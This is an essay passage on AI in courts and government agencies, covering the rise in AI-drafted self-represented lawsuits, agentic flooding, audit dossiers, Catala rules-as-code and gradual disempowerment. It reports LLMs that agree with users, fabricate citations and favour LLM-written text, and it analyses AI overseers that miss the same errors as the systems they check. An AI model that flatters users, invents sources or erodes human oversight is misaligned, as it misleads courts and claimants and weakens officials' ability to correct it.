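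The record also has to last longer than the dispute. The six months that the AI Act will require for logs could run out before a claimant hears of a debt. Colorado's three years would be enough for many appeals, but under Robodebt the Australian government questioned income from six years earlier. A sensible minimum is the period in which the agency can still demand money, plus the time allowed for an appeal.

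Detailed logs contain private information, and few taxpayers could use them, because an agent may generate hundreds of entries while handling one letter. The agency could send every refused person the summary and a list showing which documents the agent opened and which it skipped, and keep the full log for the tribunal. The taxpayer in Thornhill's example could then see within a minute that the agent had skipped her employer's letter.

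## Is the volume of procedure outgrowing the people who oversee it?

A taxpayer whose evidence the IRS overlooked could have an LLM draft her appeal within minutes. IRS staff would still have to read it, and if thousands of taxpayers did the same, they might not have enough hours to read all the appeals.

The effort of filing a claim used to keep the number of claims down. Suppose a tenant believes her former landlord owes her $1,000, and she has a 40% chance of winning in court, so the claim is worth $400 to her on average. If she needs 40 hours to learn the rules and write the complaint, and values her time at $15 an hour, suing costs her $600 and she gives up. With an LLM, she needs four hours, or $60, so she sues. The judge still needs as much time to decide the case, and the number of judges hasn't changed.

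AI agents could flood government services with requests. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) says flooding occurs when agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. Its definition of agents includes ordinary chatbots, since most can now use tools such as web search.

### More people suing without a lawyer

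The most detailed evidence comes from US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. For almost two decades, people without a lawyer accounted for about 11% of cases. By the 2025 fiscal year, their share had reached 16.8%, and the number of such cases had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

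Nearly all of the increase came from people who sue. The number of cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, while the number in which only the defendant was self-represented fell slightly. You would expect this if suing had become easier, because defendants don't choose to be in court. The growth was also largest in civil rights, foreclosure and similar cases, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was almost no growth in patent cases, which need expert witnesses and long exchanges of evidence.

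Each case also generates more paperwork. A court's docket lists every filing, order and hearing in a case. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before LLMs became widespread. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases must have grown by about 87% (2.58 / 1.38 = 1.87). A docket entry can be a 50-page motion or a new hearing date, so the courts' workload did not necessarily rise by 158%.

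### Did AI cause the increase?

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that ChatGPT caused the increase in cases filed by self-represented people. It became available to everyone in the country at once, so they had no comparable group without it and could only compare recent years with earlier ones. In all but six states, self-represented people filed more cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. That makes a local explanation, such as one court's new policy, unlikely, but some other national change could still be the cause.

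In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts suggests that economic hardship may explain some of the increase. Consumer debt and defaults have risen, and self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession and before LLMs were available. The recent growth is much larger, at 79% above the earlier average, so hardship alone probably doesn't explain it. But Tashea is right that nobody has established how many of these people would have sued without AI.

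Shah and Levy ran the text of 200 complaints from each year through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and too few by self-represented people, so the 18% doesn't show how many self-represented people use AI.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors often flag the writing of people whose first language isn't English and miss paraphrased AI text. The single flag among 800 older complaints answers the first objection well, unless many more non-native speakers now sue without a lawyer. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings.

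The Stanford researchers therefore calibrated their detectors with filings that cited nonexistent cases and so almost certainly involved AI. They estimated that in 2026, more than a third of the complaints they examined in Santa Clara resembled those filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that both figures exclude debt collection cases. Many people very likely now draft complaints with AI, but that doesn't answer Tashea's question, because some of them would have sued anyway.

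### How the new cases end

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined what happened to complaints that looked AI-written, using a sample of 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. It scored them on three signs of AI writing, which were sentences of similar length, varied vocabulary and words that LLMs overuse. Among complaints that didn't use a standard court form, the share with a high score rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

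| Complaints filed after ChatGPT's release | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Case dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints cited more law but failed more often. The difference in wins could easily be chance, since only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment and plaintiffs won three of them. The dismissals may be because federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, and extra citations don't supply those. It may also be that more people with weak cases now sue. Writing a complaint used to be so much work that they gave up, and a lawyer might have told them not to sue, whereas an LLM tends to agree with its user.

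The gap in dismissals may be smaller than it appears, because the figures cover only cases that have ended, and dismissed cases end early. AI drafting has become more common over time, so flagged complaints are probably newer on average, and more of the stronger ones may still be pending.

Shah and Levy found that outcomes hardly changed for self-represented cases as a whole. Before LLMs spread, judges dismissed about 60% of the cases that ended within 180 days, and afterwards they dismissed 63%. The findings are compatible because if about 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

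### Invented citations

An LLM can produce a false citation in a second, but the other side and the court may need several minutes to confirm that the cited case does not exist. At three minutes each, checking a brief with 20 citations takes an hour.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide list of court cases involving such errors, though it can include only errors that somebody noticed. The list had passed 1,200 entries by April 2026, about 800 of them from American courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). A federal court had recently ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* reports that when the list stood at 1,353 cases, 804 came from people without lawyers.

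Large institutions also file fabricated citations. In a former Los Angeles homeowner's lawsuit against State Farm, a lawyer for the insurer filed several motions that cited nonexistent cases. The homeowner's lawyers found them, according to LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026). The judge imposed a penalty of $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have required a report to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. Companies also receive such filings. Attorneys quoted in Lee's *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (2026) describe a wave of suits that use fabricated citations to sue mortgage servicers, the firms that collect mortgage payments.

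### Flooding outside the courts

Schmitz and colleagues looked for flooding in 13 kinds of government service in 12 countries. An LLM searched public sources and proposed 2,288 services to investigate, and one of the researchers reviewed its recommendations. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly make requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and officials or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. This left 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions.

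Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. In 87%, people used LLMs to write text and did everything else themselves. Agents that navigate government websites on their own do not yet appear to be a cause of the increase. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people applied for disability benefit with medical certificates forged using AI.

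The 84 cases can't show how common flooding is, because the researchers searched only for examples of it. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases. They can often recognise machine-written text, but a government that wants to charge for information requests also has a reason to blame AI for them. Only 25 cases include figures over several years, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT.

Schmitz and colleagues think the most exposed services are those where difficult paperwork has kept people away and where a successful request is worth a lot of money or obliges the agency to do a lot of work. Court claims and tax returns fit this description. Each person can file only one tax return, but that doesn't limit how many deductions they claim. Benefits are also vulnerable to budget shortfalls. Britain's welfare department, for instance, budgets based on how many eligible people have claimed in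 the past. If AI helped all eligible people claim, the department could run short of money even if its staff processed every form on time.

### What extra cases do to a queue

An office that receives 110 cases a month but can close only 100 adds ten to its backlog every month. After two years the backlog is 240 cases, and a new applicant waits almost two and a half months before anyone opens her file.

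Waiting times can also rise sharply in an office that is still keeping up. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and take a random amount of time, and the office deals with them one by one:

average time to completion = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If an office can handle 100 cases a month and 90 arrive, the average time is a tenth of a month, or three days. If 99 arrive, it is a whole month. A 10% rise in arrivals has made the average time ten times as long. With 90 arrivals, the office can recover quickly from a busy week because it has room for ten extra cases a month. With 99, it has room for only one, so it is often still catching up when the next busy week comes.

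Longer requests have the same effect as more requests. If each case took 10% more work, the office could close only 91 a month, and with 90 arrivals the average time would again be about a month. The model is crude. Real staff work faster when files pile up, and an office whose arrivals rose from 90 to 99 a month would take years to reach the new average.

Federal courts have not slowed so far. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases ended within 180 days about as often as before the pandemic. Total civil filings had risen by only about 14%, so the courts may have had spare capacity. Judges and clerks may also be spending less time on each filing, which would not show up in case durations. In either case, the courts might not absorb another increase as well, because most delay in a queue occurs when the office is nearly full. Only Congress can add federal judges, and its last comprehensive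 increase was in 1990.

### Fees and access

The quickest way to reduce requests is to make them harder or more expensive to submit again. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-written ones, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation on energy. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most flooding but to disadvantage people who are poor or struggle with computers.

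A fee also screens claims by size more than by merit. If an office charges $60, someone with a 90% chance of recovering $60 has no reason to file, because her expected recovery of $54 is less than the fee. Someone with a 5% chance of recovering $5,000 can expect $250, so he files. Refunding the fee to successful claimants would make filing worthwhile for her, provided she can afford the $60 up front. The current surge does not seem to come mainly from the poorest litigants, however. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

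Some measures are more precise. A Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from representing himself in his case after he "flooded" the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). A page limit would prevent 4,000-page submissions. Secure digital identities would let an agency limit how many requests each person makes, but agencies without them may need years to introduce them.

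It is hard to block harmful AI agents from government websites without also blocking helpful ones, because an agent that submits thousands of false claims may look much like one that helps a blind man renew his permit. *RADAR* (2026), a study of how easily AI agents can use government websites, recommends licensing agents and letting citizens give them a digital power of attorney.

### Claims that cost used to suppress

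Agencies may see a surge in filings as a problem even when part of it comes from people finally claiming what they are owed. Most patients whose Medicare Advantage insurer refuses to cover treatment never appeal, though most appeals succeed. An LLM could help many of them by writing the appeal.

The hypothetical agency from the discussion of appeals wrongly refused 2,000 people and rightly refused 8,000. In the table below, AI raises the share who appeal from 10% to 50% among the wrongly refused and from 1% to 20% among the rightly refused. As before, 80% of appeals by the wrongly refused succeed, as do 5% of appeals by the rightly refused.

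| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 280 | 2,600 |
| Successful appeals | 164 | 880 |
| Share that succeed | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 160 | 800 |

The agency has nine times as many appeals to hear, and a much larger share of them fail, but it also corrects five times as many of its own mistakes. A falling success rate and the higher dismissal rate that Cohen-Sasson found are therefore poor evidence that AI has made the system worse.

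The court data partly support this reading. Settlements in self-represented cases that ended within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, so more plaintiffs probably got something, although some settlements are worth little. First-time plaintiffs also account for a greater share of the flagged complaints, which suggests that the surge is not just a few serial litigants filing more. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard is valuable in itself, even for people who lose.

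The Law360 Pulse report describes two people who sued without lawyers, with different results. Nan Zhong, a software manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing four universities that had rejected his son, but none took the cases. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and one of them has partly survived a motion to dismiss. In the other case, a woman filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed her case. James Tyminski, whose firm represented the defendant, thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

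Courts can also overlook valid defences when nobody raises them. If a person sued over a debt doesn't reply, the court can give the creditor a default judgment. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 of these from Los Angeles. The court should have refused judgment altogether in 4% of them and awarded less in 10%. Human oversight of mass filings was thus already weak when companies were filing them. An LLM that helped those defendants reply would add to the court's work, but some of the replies would raise valid defences.

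### AI on both sides

Lawyers use LLMs as well. Shah and Levy found that docket entries also rose in cases with lawyers, by 23% per case, and they warn of an arms race in which both sides file more without settling more disputes. Governments have started to use AI to cope, introducing tools in 21 of the 84 possible cases of flooding, for example to sort public comments or detect forged medical certificates. Most of these tools handle a single step.

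Such tools can improve human work while leaving the decision to people. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review default judgments with and without an AI assistant that cited its sources. On the requirements that took the most searching through documents, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

The risk comes when the volume keeps growing. A claimant's agent might turn two paragraphs of facts into a 40-page submission, which the agency's agent then reduces to a page for an official. The official may learn less from that page than from the original two paragraphs. People who write their own letters may also be at a disadvantage, since evidence from essay scoring suggests that LLMs favour text written by LLMs.

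Suppose an AI system decides every file and officials can check 100 a month. If the number of files doubles every year, the officials check all of them in the first year, half in the second and about 3% in the sixth. If they picked their 100 files at random, they could still estimate how often the system is wrong. But in the sixth year, with 3,200 files a month and an error rate of 5%, they would find only about five of the 160 wrong decisions made each month.

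### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a much wider claim in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. They start by predicting that AI will become a cheaper and better alternative to people in almost every role, including decision-making. Companies and states that keep relying on people will then fall behind those that don't.

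Governments now have practical reasons to listen to citizens, because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, those reasons would weaken, even if elections continued. Changes in one area would also speed up changes in others. For example, companies that run on AI could use their wealth to influence the law. Eventually, people might be unable to reverse the process.

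Employees who read a bureaucracy's files can act as a check on it by objecting to what they see. Colleen Taylor objected to Robodebt and Sandra Palmen objected to the treatment of Dutch parents because they had seen the files. Their superiors ignored both of them, so the check was weak, but an office in which only software reads the files would lose it entirely.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios treat technology as a force that pushes society in one direction. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, and they leave out conflict and organised resistance. He expects the path to branch or reverse, but still thinks that people's reactions to the prospect of very powerful AI could themselves cause a major upheaval.

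The experience of courts and agencies so far fits Jedlička's account better. Schmitz and colleagues found governments responding in over half of their cases, and they think a collapse of services is unlikely. Judges are setting limits too. In British Columbia, Justice Susan Griffin warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). But these are responses to a modest strain, while Kulveit and colleagues write about AI that can replace people almost everywhere. And if courts or agencies respond by charging a fee or closing a website, citizens lose some of their influence over the state.

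Another objection is that people with trustworthy AI could ask it whether a new arrangement would reduce their control, and refuse the arrangement if so. The usual reply is that anyone who refused would lose out to rivals who didn't, which is a serious problem for a company or an army. But a welfare office has no rivals competing for its claimants, and the pressure on it to hand over decisions comes mainly from its backlog and its budget. A legislature can relieve both by paying for more staff or by simplifying the rules that create the work.

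## Can AI make procedures easier to understand and check?

Many of the rules that create work for courts and agencies began as attempts to keep officials accountable. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the United States has accumulated so many of these rules that few people can follow the system, and that AI could make it understandable again without making it simpler. Other researchers write laws as code so people can check them, or search statutes for obsolete duties.

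### How procedure piled up

Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, begins with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 because courts and state legislatures could not work out fair railway freight rates. Its experts could, but outsiders struggled to tell whether the experts were right. Courts came to check what they could follow, such as whether the commission had held a hearing and had evidence for its decision. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". An agency has to become more complex to deal with a complex problem, which makes it harder to oversee.

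The pattern recurred with the economic agencies of the 1930s and the pollution models of the 1970s and 1980s. Each time, the law required more records and reasons and rarely dropped the old requirements. Companies learned to submit objections that would help them in a later lawsuit, and agencies wrote longer documents to defend their decisions in court. Unlike a construction company, the asthmatic children who will breathe the air can't afford to take part in this process.

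Caputo's example is the national limit on fine particles in the air, which the Environmental Protection Agency lowered from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024. The change took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, which would take one person about 13 working years at two minutes per comment. It also wrote a 200-page explanation, although the statute asks for a "concise" one.

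The Trump administration later asked a federal appeals court to strike down the limit, which would have spared the government from going through the rulemaking process again to repeal it. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the court upheld the limit in June 2026. The requirements that had slowed the new limit also made it harder for the government to drop it quickly, which is a reason not to treat all this procedure as waste.

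Caputo wants to keep such protections and use AI to make them easier to understand. A legislator's assistant could ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and get references to the record. The agency could group the 700,000 comments by objection and answer each objection once. He expects AI to help most with benefit claims and similar cases, where officials apply fairly definite criteria. AI can also help people follow a technical dispute about air pollution, but he thinks it should not decide how much economic disruption cleaner air is worth.

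An agency that runs the chatbot explaining its own proposal is tempted to make the proposal look good. Caputo would require the agency to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them, and to have an outside body check samples of the chatbot's answers.

### A dossier, a trigger and a reward

The first of Caputo's three legal proposals is a dossier on every AI system an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would record what the system does, what data it uses, how often it is wrong for different groups, how the agency monitors it and which official is responsible. The dossier would become part of the record that courts review, so a taxpayer could use a gap in it, such as the missing test records at the IRS, to challenge the agency's decision.

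The system that a dossier describes also influences the rest of the record. Talbert (2026) points out in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that software which officials must use affects what evidence reaches the courts. If a form has no space for a claimant's explanation, a judge may never learn that she gave one.

Under the second proposal, an agency that materially changes a model would have to update the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effects. If the change effectively amends a rule, the agency would have to follow the normal procedure for amending rules. Caputo would judge whether a change is material by how it alters outcomes, the factors behind them, their effects on different groups and the model's basic design.

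Overall approval rates would be a poor test of how much an update changes decisions. Suppose an agency replaces a model that handles 100,000 disability claims a year. Both versions approve 60%, but the new one refuses 4,000 people the old one would have approved and approves 4,000 it would have refused, so 8,000 people get a different decision. The agency could detect this by running the same past claims through both versions. It should also compare each update with the last version it announced, because ten small updates could otherwise add up to a large change without ever triggering the rule.

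The third proposal, "deference to audit", would give agencies a reason to test their systems. If an agency met set standards and an independent party verified this, courts would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit had missed.

### Who would do the auditing?

Caputo suggests audit units inside agencies, outside checks by GAO and inspectors general, and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact. He accepts that internal auditors may share their colleagues' blind spots. Such units are also vulnerable to budget cuts, as the IRS's AI governance team was. A central office in the White House would answer to the same president as most of the agencies it checked. GAO is more independent because it works for Congress. But if one team needed three months per system, auditing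 the 445 high-impact federal uses once a year would take more than 110 teams.

Auditors also need access to the model, its logs and realistic test cases, which a vendor may refuse to provide. Caputo proposes writing audit rights into contracts and letting courts examine trade secrets in confidence. He argues that a system should not make decisions that affect people's rights if it is so secret that nobody can evaluate it. The secret formula used to score Houston's teachers would not have met this standard.

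He also says he would be proved wrong if audit costs grew as fast as the systems' complexity, because the dossier would then be one more layer of procedure. A $1 million audit of a system that decides a million cases costs $1 per case, or 50 cents if the caseload doubles. But if the vendor replaces the model four times a year and each version needs a full audit, the annual cost quadruples even if the system decides no more cases. His proposal therefore depends on auditors being able to reuse most of their tests.

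AI could reduce the cost by checking other AI systems, and it could examine every case instead of a sample. But both systems might make the same mistakes. Suppose an agency's system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and 30 of those errors come from misreading one rule that the AI overseer misreads in the same way. If the overseer catches 90% of the other 20, it finds 18 errors and reports an error rate of 1.8% instead of 5%. A court that defers to audits might then presume that the system was reasonable, which would make the misreading harder to challenge.

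A model from another developer might help, though it may have been trained on much of the same text. It would be safer to check a sample against evidence that neither system produced, such as employers' payroll records.

### Turning a rule into code

When a law amounts to a calculation, people can check the rule itself. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) introduced Catala, a programming language for such laws. A lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together and put the code for each paragraph next to its text. Laws usually state a general rule first and exceptions later, sometimes pages later. Catala keeps that order, so a lawyer can compare the code with the statute paragraph by paragraph. If two exceptions apply at once and the code does not rank them, the program reports a conflict instead of picking one.

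One of their examples is Section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people sell their main home without paying tax on all of the profit. The general limit is $250,000. A surviving spouse who has not remarried gets $500,000 if the sale takes place "not later than 2 years after the date of death" and the couple met certain conditions just before the death. In simplified form, the code is:

limit = $250,000

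exception: limit = $500,000 if the seller is an unmarried surviving spouse, the couple met the conditions, and date of sale ≤ date of death + 2 years

This does not fully cover deaths on 29 February. Suppose a man died on 29 February 2020 and his widow sold their home on 1 March 2022 at a profit of $450,000. Because 2022 had no 29 February, the program has to use another date.

| How the program rounds | Last day for the higher limit | Taxable profit |
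|---|---|---|
| Down | 28 February 2022 | $200,000 |
| Up | 1 March 2022 | $0 |

At a tax rate of 15%, the difference is $30,000. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) found that common software makes this choice without warning. Java's standard date library rounds down, while a date tool common on Linux computers gives 1 March. A programmer who used either one would settle a question of tax law, probably without noticing.

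When a date calculation is ambiguous, Catala stops with an error until somebody states which way to round, preferably with a legal reason. One article of French civil procedure, for example, requires rounding deadlines down. Monat and his co-authors also built a tool that searches for ambiguous calculations before the program goes into use. It found two in a Catala version of France's housing benefits, which runs to about 20,000 lines including the text of the law. After the researchers supplied some missing durations by hand, the tool found 16 more, ten of which could arise only for dates before 2023.

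Few claimants were born on 29 February, but programmers fill gaps in the law in other areas besides dates. *Rules, Computation and Politics* rebuilds the housing-benefit calculation without access to the official code and identifies three types of small choices that usually go unnoticed.

### How well does it work?

Merigoux and his co-authors also coded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which rests on 27 articles of law as well as executive orders. Their results matched the official simulator in the cases they could compare. But when they read the simulator's source code, they found it had left out a rule that exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap. The simulator's developers then corrected the error.

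A lawyer who reads code next to the law can still miss a mistake. In a small test, 18 French law students who were new to programming and American tax law read the Catala version of Section 121, in which the researchers had reversed one comparison. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but five of them had not spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging after a two-hour introduction.

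LLMs can speed up the translation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1, now an old model, turned French tax law into Catala code with valid syntax 88.8% of the time. Valid syntax means only that the code follows the language's grammar, which the students' faulty version would have done too.

A better test is whether the code gives the right answer in real cases, but *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) finds that earlier projects mostly compared their code with an agency's own program or calculator. If the agency has misread the law and the researchers make the same mistake, the results will match even though both are wrong.

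Catala is still some way from running a national benefits system. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reports two proofs of concept, one with France's family-benefits fund and one with its tax authority. Translating a law faithfully into code also doesn't make the law less harsh. A perfect Catala version of the Dutch all-or-nothing rule would still have reclaimed a family's whole childcare benefit.

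### Why "reasonable" does not fit

Merigoux and his co-authors limit Catala to laws that need little human judgement. Suppose a regulation stops unemployment benefit for anyone who leaves a job without "good cause". A programmer could list illness, unpaid wages and harassment as good causes. A mother who resigned because her employer moved her to night shifts would lose her benefit, although an official might have accepted her reason. Adding night shifts to the list would help her but not the next person with an unforeseen problem. Legislators use terms like "good cause" because they cannot list every case in advance, so a program that replaces the term with a fixed list changes the law.

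The alternative is to make "good cause" a yes-or-no input that somebody supplies. Even the Catala code for Section 121 depends on a judgement made outside the code. It takes the periods when a house was the owner's "principal residence" as given, and someone who divides her year between two houses may disagree with the tax authority about them. An LLM could read her evidence and suggest an answer, but nobody can check that answer line by line. Keeping the judgement separate from the calculation at least lets her see whether she needs to contest the judgement or the calculation.

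### Finding rules that nobody needs

Congress does not know how many reports it requires from agencies. Official estimates range from 2,500 to 3,359, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA. Stanford RegLab's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025) describes an AI tool called STARA that searches statutes for such requirements. According to *What Is the Law?*, STARA is substantially more accurate than off-the-shelf language models and found provisions that earlier surveys had missed.

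San Francisco used STARA to search nearly 16 million words of city law for reports that the law requires. Officials then asked each department which ones were still useful. The city attorney proposed deleting or merging 174 of them (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology*), or 36% of the total, according to the Niskanen Center's *Modernizing municipal code with technology* (2025). The Stanford group behind STARA later searched 500 million words of state statutes, and New York's governor drew on the results when she ordered agencies to remove outdated requirements, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI is helping states cut through decades of red tape*.

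These figures measure the number of reports and words, not hours saved or improvements in services. Some reports exist so that outsiders can check a department, and the department that has to write such a report may be biased about whether anyone needs it. The AI only finds the reporting duties, so the city still needs someone to ask the people who read the reports whether they need them.

Coded rules can also help people claim what they are owed. In 2014 a French government team launched Mes Aides, an online simulator that quickly estimated which benefits a household could get. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) reports that the government merged it into a larger platform in 2020 after internal disputes over authority, but gives no figure for how many people claimed a benefit because of it. A simulator can also expose official mistakes, as Civio's did with Spain's BOSCO program.

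### Will legislators stop simplifying?

If software can apply complicated rules, legislators have less reason to write simple ones. Each exception in a tax law benefits somebody who will defend it. Officials who had to apply 40 exceptions by hand would complain, but automation removes that pressure to simplify. Caputo notes that tax software companies whose business depends on complicated returns have already lobbied against simpler filing.

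Software also reduces the agency's work more than the claimant's. *Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022) reports that more than 5.5 million people receive French housing benefits. If a new condition required each of them to spend ten minutes finding another document, that would take over 900,000 hours in total. The compiled Catala program for family benefits takes half a millisecond per household. At that speed, a computer would recalculate all 5.5 million claims in about 46 minutes.

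Laws become complex without AI, however. France built up its housing benefits through separate reforms in 1945, 1971 and 1977, and Merigoux and his Catala co-authors expect no drastic simplification of the law anywhere, because political compromises require fine distinctions. If they are right, refusing better tools would leave people with the same rules and more mistakes. DLA Piper's *Transfer of VAT provisions from the French Tax Code* (2026) describes a redraft of France's VAT rules, due to apply from September 2026, that aims to make them more readable but may not reduce their number.

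San Francisco's search is evidence that AI can make rules easier to simplify, and there is no comparable evidence yet that AI has led legislators to add rules. That risk remains because the hours claimants spend do not appear in any agency's budget. A legislature could require an estimate of those hours before it adds a condition, so that members would see the 900,000 hours before they vote.
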